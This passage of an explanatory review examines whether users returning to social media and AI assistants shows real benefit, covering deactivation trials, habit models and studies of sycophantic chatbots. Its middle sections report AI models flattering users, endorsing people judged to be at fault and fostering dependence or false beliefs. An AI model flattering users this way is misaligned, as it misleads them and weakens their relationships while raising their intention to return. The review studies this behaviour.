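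The antibiotic studies suggest a second check, separating what users asked for from what was warranted. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 requests to a health assistant and judge that it should grant 600 and refuse 400, such as requests for reassurance about chest pain. Two versions of the assistant grant 90% of the warranted requests, but version A grants 80% of the unwarranted ones and version B grants 30%. Users give five stars 90% of the time when they get what they asked for and 70% of the time when they don't, a difference close to the one Martinez and colleagues found.

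Version A grants 860 requests and gets five stars in 87.2% of conversations, while version B grants 660 and gets five stars in 83.2%. The company would conclude that version A is clearly better, but the entire difference would come from 200 requests that the assistant should have refused. Reporting ratings separately for the two kinds of request would reveal this. It would also show whether a better explanation could raise version B's ratings without granting more unwarranted requests, as the pediatricians' results suggest it might.

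Somebody still has to decide which requests are warranted. Doctors have guidelines for treating colds, based on decades of trials, but there are no such guidelines for responding to a man who wants to hear that his sister owes him an apology.

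## Social media: repeated use and wellbeing

Social media use is more voluntary than hospital visits, and many people open the apps every day. More than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day. If returning proved benefit, these apps would be among the most beneficial products ever made. Users can judge much of what they get, since they know at once whether a video made them laugh. The doubts are about whether people are free to leave and whether coming back fits aims they would endorse on reflection, which are the other two conditions for trusting a return visit.

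### Using more than one planned to

Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person use more of it later, and a self-control problem means that a person plans to cut down but doesn't when the time comes. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 to measure both. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

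To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their usual daily use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that habit played a part, since the effect of the money alone should have ended with the payments.

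To measure self-control, the researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. In the group, 89% set limits without being paid to, though people who expect to follow their own plans would not need them. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks, and its members were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

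Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice what the limits removed, perhaps partly because some participants could override their limits immediately. The 31% also includes web browsing, some of which had nothing to do with social media. Their original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), reports that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

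Participants varied widely around this average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

If 48 minutes is 31% of use, the average participant used these apps for about 155 minutes a day and would have used them for about 107 without self-control problems. Someone who uses them for 107 minutes a day still opens them every day. Self-control problems therefore probably increase time spent much more than daily retention, and a company that counted returning users would hardly notice these problems.

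### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model this conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a platform wants to serve its users well but observes only their behavior. Each user has an impulsive self, which wants the next item now, and a reflective self, which cares whether the session is worth the time. Both influence whether the user continues.

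A simplified case with invented numbers shows how engagement and value can separate. Suppose a man opens a video app each evening, and every video lasts one minute. His reflective self values each of the first few videos at 3 points and each minute of his time at 1 point, so a good video leaves him 2 points better off. After the good videos run out, each further video is worth nothing and costs him a point. His reflective self would stop there, but his impulsive self keeps him watching with probability p after each video. On average, he watches

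extra videos = p / (1 − p).

| Version of the app | Good videos | p | Average minutes | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| More good videos | 8 | 0.80 | 12 | 12 |
| Harder to stop | 5 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 5 | 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

In the original version, he gains 10 points from the good videos and loses 4 on the extra ones. The next two versions both raise his viewing time, but one doubles the session's value and the other removes most of that value. A company that maximizes viewing time would choose the version that is harder to stop watching.

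Retention would provide no warning either, because he opens the app every evening as long as he expects a session to have positive value. His return rate is therefore the same at 6 points as at 1. When p passes about 0.91, the expected value drops below zero and he deletes the app. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model produces the same sequence, with engagement rising steadily until users suddenly quit "cold turkey".

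That assumes he knows how hard the app is to put down. If p is 0.95 but he believes it is 0.90, he expects to gain 1 point each evening and keeps coming back, even though he loses 9. The participants in the time-limit experiment made this kind of mistake, consistently underestimating how much they would use the apps.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest a way to tell the two kinds of change apart. A feature is addictive, in their sense, if users would choose in advance to do without it, even though they use it when it is there. It is merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. In the example, the man would happily plan a 12-minute session with eight good videos, but he would set a limit on the version that keeps him for 14 minutes.

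### Ranking posts by what people say they want

If people's behaviour mostly reflects impulse, a platform could instead ask them what they want on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what this would change on Twitter. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with the posts a newest-first feed would have shown them.

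The algorithm, which ranked posts by engagement, showed more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not say they preferred the political posts it selected.

Milli and colleagues then examined a feed ranked by users' stated preferences. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards opponents, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with what users already believed. Users may ask to see fewer posts from opponents because the posts are abusive or because the users disagree with them, and a ranking based on their answers would hide both kinds.

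Asking users what they want therefore fixes one error but can introduce another, because a person may, on reflection, want less anger and still want more agreement than is good for their understanding. Return intention has the same problem because it is also a stated preference. It can show that someone regrets a habit, but not that the habit harms them in ways they don't recognize.

### Paying people to leave

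Paying people to stop using social media tests more directly whether returning does them good. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes an experiment that Hunt Allcott and others published in 2020. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for a month. The median answer was $100. The researchers then randomly chose half of those who asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate for four weeks.

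The people who left became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations on a combined index, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about politics.

Several weeks after their month off Facebook, people were using it less than the control group, and more of them had deleted the app from their phones. But when the researchers asked how much they would want to be paid to stay off for another month, the median was still about $86. By this measure, their wish to return remained strong, even though the month away had left them feeling slightly better.

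Sunstein offers several explanations, all speculative. People may have started from the $100 they had named earlier and adjusted it only a little. The improvement may have been too small to notice, or they may not have connected it with leaving Facebook. They may also have disliked being the odd one out. Or they may have wanted things that a survey of moods doesn't capture, such as political news and contact with friends, and accepted a little anxiety in exchange.

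If the last explanation is right, returning to Facebook was a sensible choice and the wellbeing index was too narrow. If people simply failed to notice the improvement, their wish to return is poor evidence of benefit. The experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed.

The price users put on Facebook also depends heavily on the question. In a national survey by Sunstein, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but would want $99 a month to stop. People normally ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but often only about twice as much. Some users may have given low answers to protest being charged for something free, and others because they think they are wasting their time on the site.

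### A larger experiment with smaller effects

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of five extra weeks away.

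Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they measured. The researchers did not ask how much payment participants would want to stay away longer, so the study can't show whether the earlier puzzle about the $86 would recur.

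Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on the study. The independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block the results.

These numbers give a lot of support to sceptics of the case against social media. An average psychological treatment, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook improved it by about 22% as much, and leaving Instagram by about 15%. On the original survey questions, the average change was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Seven earlier experiments found an average effect of 0.11 SD, but those experiments were much smaller.

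The bonus in the time-limit experiment also improved overall wellbeing by a modest 0.09 SD, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Its effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance.

Many users gain from social media, and an average effect near zero can include both large gains and large losses. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of adolescents in which social media use was linked to better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest. In the larger deactivation study, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while no other age and sex group showed a clear effect. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be repeated.

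The experiments may also understate the effect of leaving social media altogether. Participants moved about three-quarters of the time they saved on Facebook, and all the time they saved on Instagram, to other apps on their phones. The results therefore mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with the apps people used instead, much as the trial of AVA compared it with other AI services. But fewer than 1% of the people invited finished the study, and it excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave. Those people probably value the platforms most, and leaving might have made them worse off.

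These findings show that people can return to social media every day, and ask for a substantial sum to stop, without it improving their mood. For judging whether willingness to return measures quality, this matters more than whether the harm is 0.04 or 0.11 standard deviations. The findings don't support the claim that social media makes the average adult miserable.

### Why someone might pay for everyone to quit

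In all these experiments, people left while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, studied what would happen if friends left too. They asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions about TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, navigation apps. Students could expect real offers based on their answers, so those who exaggerated risked missing a deal they wanted.

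Students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average user wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. When the researchers told them that other participating students at their university would also receive offers to leave, the prices fell to $39 and $37, since a platform is worth less with fewer friends on it.

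The last question was about deactivating the accounts of all participating students on campus, including the respondent's own. Now the average user was willing to pay $24 to have the TikTok accounts deactivated and $6 for the Instagram accounts. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence.

The answers are consistent when placed on one scale, though they may look contradictory at first. The average TikTok user would pay $24 to be on a campus without the platform. If that campus is valued at $0, life on a campus with TikTok is worth −$24. Quitting while everyone else stays is worth $55 less than that, or −$79.

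| Situation for the average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| The student and everyone else use it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone else uses it, and the student leaves | −$79 | −$53 |

For a student who can decide only for herself, staying on TikTok is worth −$24 and leaving is worth −$79, so she stays and comes back every day. Sunstein compares this to a party that someone wishes weren't happening but would hate to miss. Among users who wished the platforms didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

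This problem differs from a lack of self-control, because the student may know exactly what TikTok does for her and use it exactly as she planned. Her return does show a benefit in a narrow sense, since she is $55 better off using TikTok than quitting by herself. But it isn't evidence that TikTok's existence has improved her life. An ordinary A/B test would miss the problem too, because the students it kept off TikTok would still have friends using it.

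There are reasons to treat the dollar figures with caution. According to the working paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and students put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's presence even less, so doubt probably led the study to understate how much students wanted the platform gone. Some students may also have been paying to get their friends off their phones. Only 5% of participants wanted a world without maps apps, which suggests that they weren't objecting to technology in general. That doesn't rule out annoyance at friends' phone use, though, because few people mind a friend looking up a route.

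Asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. Instagram looks worse than TikTok by this measure, though the dollar valuations rank them the other way. Students are also unusually exposed to one another's social lives, and some of the researchers have founded a company that organizes collective breaks from social media. The size of the trap is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that it exists for these students is fairly good.

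The trap also complicates estimates of what social media is worth. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that overuse from self-control problems costs people in the United States about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. On those figures, the benefits of social media far outweigh the cost of overuse. But most of this research assumes that everyone else keeps using the platform. By that method, TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average student, even though that student would pay to have everyone stop using it.

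Companies can also profit by making things worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok doesn't let people without an account see the comments on videos. A feature like this can raise retention without giving users anything new.

### What carries over to assistants

Habit probably also brings people back to AI assistants, since opening one takes as little effort as opening Instagram. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, just two short tasks with AI made people more likely to choose it again.

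Self-control problems with assistants are likely to look different from those with social media. A feed always offers another item, while an assistant usually answers and then stops until the next request, so overuse may show up less in time spent than in the kind of help people ask for. The chess students, for example, pressed the button for the best move more and more often, even though they believed it would hurt their learning.

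The remedy could be similar, though. In the time-limit experiment, some participants had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit, on the theory that temptation often fades quickly. On Monday, Lena could tell her assistant to give only hints unless she asks for a full solution, and then to wait ten minutes before showing it. If most students chose that setting in advance but kept asking for solutions late at night, their requests would be poor evidence of what they wanted on reflection.

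Li, Jiang and Liu hypothesize that assistants could influence users more closely than feeds do. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, while an assistant can write each reply to fit the user's last message and may remember what the user said weeks ago. They note that the same abilities can make advice more useful. Whether people feel better or worse without AI needs to be studied separately, and the next section discusses a 2026 deactivation experiment on this question.

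The fear of missing out, in its usual form, seems least likely to carry over from social media to AI assistants. Conversations with an assistant are mostly private, so someone who stops using one doesn't miss friends' news or jokes.

But Sunstein notes that people may also fear falling behind others who use something they don't. Suppose a university grades a class on a curve, and half the students start using an assistant to polish their essays. The others may feel they have to follow, even though the number of top marks won't change. Each student might want payment to be the only one to give up the assistant, yet be willing to pay for the whole class to give it up.

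## AI advice and companionship: what users prefer and what follows

Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. In experiments published in *Science* in March 2026, they measured intention to return and a possible harm in the same people. The participants were in a position like that of the hypothetical man whose assistant told him that his sister owed him an apology.

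The researchers first checked how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They gave the posts to 11 leading models, which on average endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

### Three experiments on quarrels

In studies 2a and 2b, each participant imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, without knowing that the community had ruled against that person. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the person's behaviour, wrote a message to the other party, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise mend things. Study 2a also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In study 2b, some participants believed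 that a human had written the reply, although an AI had written every reply.

In study 3, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a live model for eight turns. The agreeable version of the model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

The table shows how people who got the agreeable replies differed from those who got the critical ones. The last column is in points on a seven-point scale.

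| Study | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Willingness to return for similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower | 0.83 higher |
| 2b, imagined dispute, supposed author varied | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower | 0.96 higher |
| 3, own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower | 0.61 higher |

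In studies 2a and 3, Cheng and colleagues reported that agreeable replies raised people's intention to return by about 13%. People also rated the quality of these replies 9% to 15% higher and trusted the model more. A company that chose between the two versions by any of these measures would have picked the one that left people less willing to reconcile.

Participants had little chance of noticing the problem. Many described the agreeable model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which users would need in order to doubt the advice.

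Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author detectably changed how much the replies swayed people. But participants were 0.67 points more willing to return to the author when a label led them to think the advice came from a human.

### Agreement compared with criticism

These experiments had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval, so they compared agreement with disapproval. The difference they measured therefore has two parts:

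agreement − criticism = (agreement − neutral) + (neutral − criticism).

If criticism accounts for more of the difference than flattery does, the main finding is that criticism makes people more willing to apologize and less willing to return. That would still be a problem for willingness to return as a measure of quality, but it would be weaker evidence that flattery does harm. The relative size of the two effects also matters to a company whose realistic alternative to a flattering assistant is an impartial one.

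Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the first part in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Two of the researchers also worked on the *Science* paper. Among 1,099 participants, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more, and saw that person's side no less, than those who discussed it with a neutral AI. This doesn't contradict the *Science* paper, because blame is different from willingness to apologize. But it suggests that part of what the table shows as harm from sycophancy may instead be the benefit of criticism.

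The outcomes were also mostly intentions, which people often fail to act on. The messages participants wrote are closer to actions. In them, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones. But each participant had only one session, and talking to a friend the next day might have changed their mind.

Repairing the conflict is not always the right outcome either. The community's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts in study 3, and some participants were presumably in the right. Someone who always apologizes to a bullying partner may be better off hearing that they did nothing wrong. An assistant that hears only one side can't easily tell these cases apart, so it has a reason not to endorse everyone. For the same reason, researchers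 can't count every lost apology as a harm.

The evidence on return is firmer than the evidence on harm. All three experiments found that people would rather go back to the assistant that agreed with them, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for age, personality and attitudes to AI.

### Ratings before and after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to check 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could give the user false beliefs, if the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, or if the assistant takes over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values. For example, a user asks whether a partner is being manipulative, and the assistant says yes without question.

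Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked on the study, puts the rate at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. The potential for distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5%, and close to zero in conversations about software.

Claude users can rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the baseline, for all three kinds. When there were signs that the potential had become real, approval fell below the baseline if users seemed to have taken on the assistant's moral judgements or acted on its scripts, but stayed high if they had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

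The distinction between experience goods and credence goods may explain the exception, since the rating became more accurate only where users soon saw what the advice had done. A person who sends an ex-partner a message that Claude drafted soon gets a reply or finds that the ex-partner has blocked them. Users in this position wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who came to believe that the police were watching them got no such correction, and most of them continued to believe it.

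There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the ratings. Few people press the button, and those who do have probably had an unusually good or bad experience. The baseline also includes conversations about code, where failures are easy to see, so conversations about relationships might get more thumbs-up regardless of how well the assistant handled them. And the classifiers analyzed only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone whose regret came later and who never mentioned it to Claude.

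The study also describes people whose repeated returns are weak evidence that they benefited. Some asked for romantic messages to use word for word, sent them, and came back for the next line, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some of the most dependent users kept coming back after saying that they meant to act on their own. Their returns most clearly fail the condition that returning should fit aims people would endorse on reflection, although Sharma and colleagues allow that other users may want to defer to someone.

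### Three weeks of advice

A single chat can't show whether people tire of flattery or whether friends correct its effects. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults, chosen to match the census for age, sex and ethnicity, and followed them for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned the user's views, or no AI. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and differed mainly in their instructions.

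People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm. They analysed data from 1,364 participants. The main comparison was with the neutral AI, a condition the *Science* experiments lacked.

Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful, felt better right after them, and were more inclined to act on the advice. Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assigned AI and to close friends and family. People still favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The smaller gap roughly indicates a greater intention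 to return to the sycophantic AI, relative to the main alternative of friends and family.

The sycophantic group saw few benefits. They did not feel better understood by other people, become more open to being wrong, or differ from the other AI groups in overall mood. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD), although they spent just as much time with others.

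Ibrahim and colleagues think that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by others than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13. People with a smaller gap were less satisfied with their social lives. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the gap.

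An earlier experiment by the same team gives it some support. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people predicted how a talk about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD), so some might not have raised it with the other person.

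A drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow or fade. The drop did not depend on having few friends or being unusually trusting of AI, so the researchers found no vulnerable minority that accounted for it.

They also ran a separate study in which 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. So people prefer agreement to neutrality as well as to criticism, which the *Science* experiments couldn't show.

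People who picked the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that also asked users why they chose a version would learn that many of these users were not claiming to have been helped. However, nearly half chose another version, and a company that kept only the most popular one would no longer offer what those people wanted.

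### How use changes what people want

Using an AI assistant can change what a person wants next. Their willingness to return may therefore come partly from that change, although it is usually treated as a judgment of the last conversation.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) begins with two short experiments. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice.

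People who had wanted the AI and got it rated the chat well above either kind of chat with a human, while people who had wanted a human and got the AI mostly rated it no better than a human. The AI's replies were equally empathetic in both groups, according to an automated check, so the ratings depended partly on what people had wanted. A company whose users have all chosen to talk to its AI will therefore get higher ratings than it would get for the same conversations with people who hadn't.

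After the chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences follow experience, but their counts suggest that most of the change came from the human conversations. Before the chat, about 68% of the AI group had chosen AI, so that share rose by only about two points. In the human group, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Talking with a friendly stranger for five minutes evidently made people less wary of strangers, and they found their partners less judgmental than they had expected.

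A longer trial, run for 28 days in collaboration with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. The final analysis covered 981 people, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

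| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Daily use changed what people wanted when they discussed personal topics, but barely did when they discussed other things. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people would choose a human than an AI.

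The groups' preferences already differed at the start, by more than random assignment would normally produce. One possible reason is that many of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or broke the rules, perhaps for different reasons in each group. The analysis adjusted for starting preferences and still found the shift. That result is based on what people said they would choose, not on whom they later talked to.

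The shift may have occurred because people who had never discussed their problems with ChatGPT learned that it was good at discussing them, which would make their new preference better informed than the old one. Alternatively, people may have grown used to being soothed. Participants whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to want AI afterwards, but so were those who shared more of their problems, and this part of the analysis was not experimental. Whether the shift reflected learning or habit depends on whether the conversations helped people.

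### The same month, judged by wellbeing

The same trial can help answer that, because it also measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that neither the assigned topic (personal or non-personal) nor the assigned mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) had a significant effect on any of the four.

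OpenAI's earlier *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, described differences between the conditions. For example, it linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less emotional dependence. The updated paper does not support the conclusion that the conditions caused these differences.

Together, the two papers show a change in preference without a matching change in wellbeing. A month of personal conversations raised the share of people who would choose AI by nearly 12 percentage points, while a month of non-personal ones left it unchanged, yet the two groups ended up about equally lonely. The wellbeing measures don't support the conclusion a product team would probably draw from the increase, that personal conversations had helped people, or the one a critic might draw, that they had hooked people.

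Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT daily, so it compared ways of using it and can't show how users would have fared without it.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. The researchers randomized the topic and the voice, but participants decided how long to chat beyond the daily minimum. The comparison between heavy and light users is therefore observational, even though it comes from a randomized trial, and does not establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

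Heavy users of a chatbot can be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anybody. Suppose 50 participants have nobody to talk to in the evenings, so they score 60 on a loneliness scale and chat for 20 minutes a day, while another 50 have company, score 40 and chat for six minutes. Adjusting for how lonely people were on the first day only partly solves this problem, because a break-up in the second week could make someone both lonelier and more likely to chat.

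The link could still be partly causal. Li and colleagues note more generally that an assistant may be a cause of users' growing isolation, a response to it, or both. OpenAI likewise describes the correlations as "not causal". To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign how many minutes people spend with the assistant, or take it away.

The same caution applies when heavy use is correlated with good outcomes. If a company found that its most frequent users were its happiest, that would not show that its product had made them happier.

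### Companion chatbots

People who use an AI as a companion, rather than for advice, often want to feel less lonely, so loneliness is a fair test of whether it works for them. Some studies have found that AI companions help. Li and colleagues cite research that measured loneliness over a week and found momentary drops after people used them, and Julian De Freitas and others concluded in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026 that they reduce loneliness.

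Longer trials have found smaller effects. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had participants spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. They did this an average of 6.6 days a week. The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

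Participants given the chatbot did report a stronger desire to connect with others, both after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). The trial doesn't show whether this was because the chatbot reminded them what company was like, which would be good news, or because it left them wanting something it couldn't give, which would be less good.

404 Media reports that in an experiment with college students, texting with a randomly chosen human peer had a significant effect on loneliness, while texting with a chatbot did not. The laboratory that ran the experiment also surveyed more than 2,000 people over a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier, a link with the same ambiguity as the one in the ChatGPT trial. *Living with AI Companions*, the study of Character.AI users, found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people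 and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is one way use could do harm, but this study also followed people who had chosen their own level of use.

These results are compatible if a companion brings relief that doesn't last. A person may feel less lonely for an hour after every chat and be just as lonely at the end of the month. An app that asks for a rating when the chat ends will measure the short-term relief. This is only a possibility, since differences between the chatbots or between the participants could also explain the mixed findings.

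*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, directly compared how much users liked a companion chatbot with how they fared. It examined 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 people in Guingrich and Graziano's trial who had used Replika, a companion app. Preference for the chatbot did not correlate with wellbeing.

In users' conversations with Replika, the signs that someone liked the chatbot were mostly different from the signs that they were getting worse. Users' preference was linked to how close they made the relationship sound, how much they praised the chatbot, and how much they criticized themselves or dwelt on the same negative thoughts. A largely separate set of distress signals accompanied worsening self-esteem and social health.

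With only 52 people in the thesis's sample, a correlation has to be about 0.27 or larger to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest link in either direction. The thesis also compared users of one app, so a company can't use its results to determine which version would do people more good, as with Lena's two assistants.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Most people use assistants for work and information, not for company, and an experiment suggests that this use can also affect their social lives. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the design of the Facebook experiments, randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts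 for messages sent from other devices.

About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for one day, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also met more people in person (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD), but their working time did not differ measurably. Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, and the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives.

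Using ChatGPT had no significant effect on mood or wider psychological wellbeing, either during the two weeks or afterwards.

Everyday changes in behavior probably explain the effect. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversation. But only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help that AI would otherwise have given, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life, so a minority of participants may account for much of the average effect.

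The result is still fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the effect they found, and small effects that only just pass a significance test often shrink in replications. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

Uneven dropout also makes the result less certain. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, probably because the two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the one-day group less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group mostly had busy social lives, that group would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they measured. The follow-up, where the effect was largest, included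 only 442 people.

The study excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI, so it provides little evidence about the people who depend on it most. Among participants, the effect was larger for those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with their daily minutes of use. This is another reason not to treat heavy use as a measure of harm.

Afterwards, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. The two-week group may have meant to cut down but not managed it, or there may have been too few records to detect a real change. Either way, ChatGPT's retention figures would have shown little sign of any change in these users.

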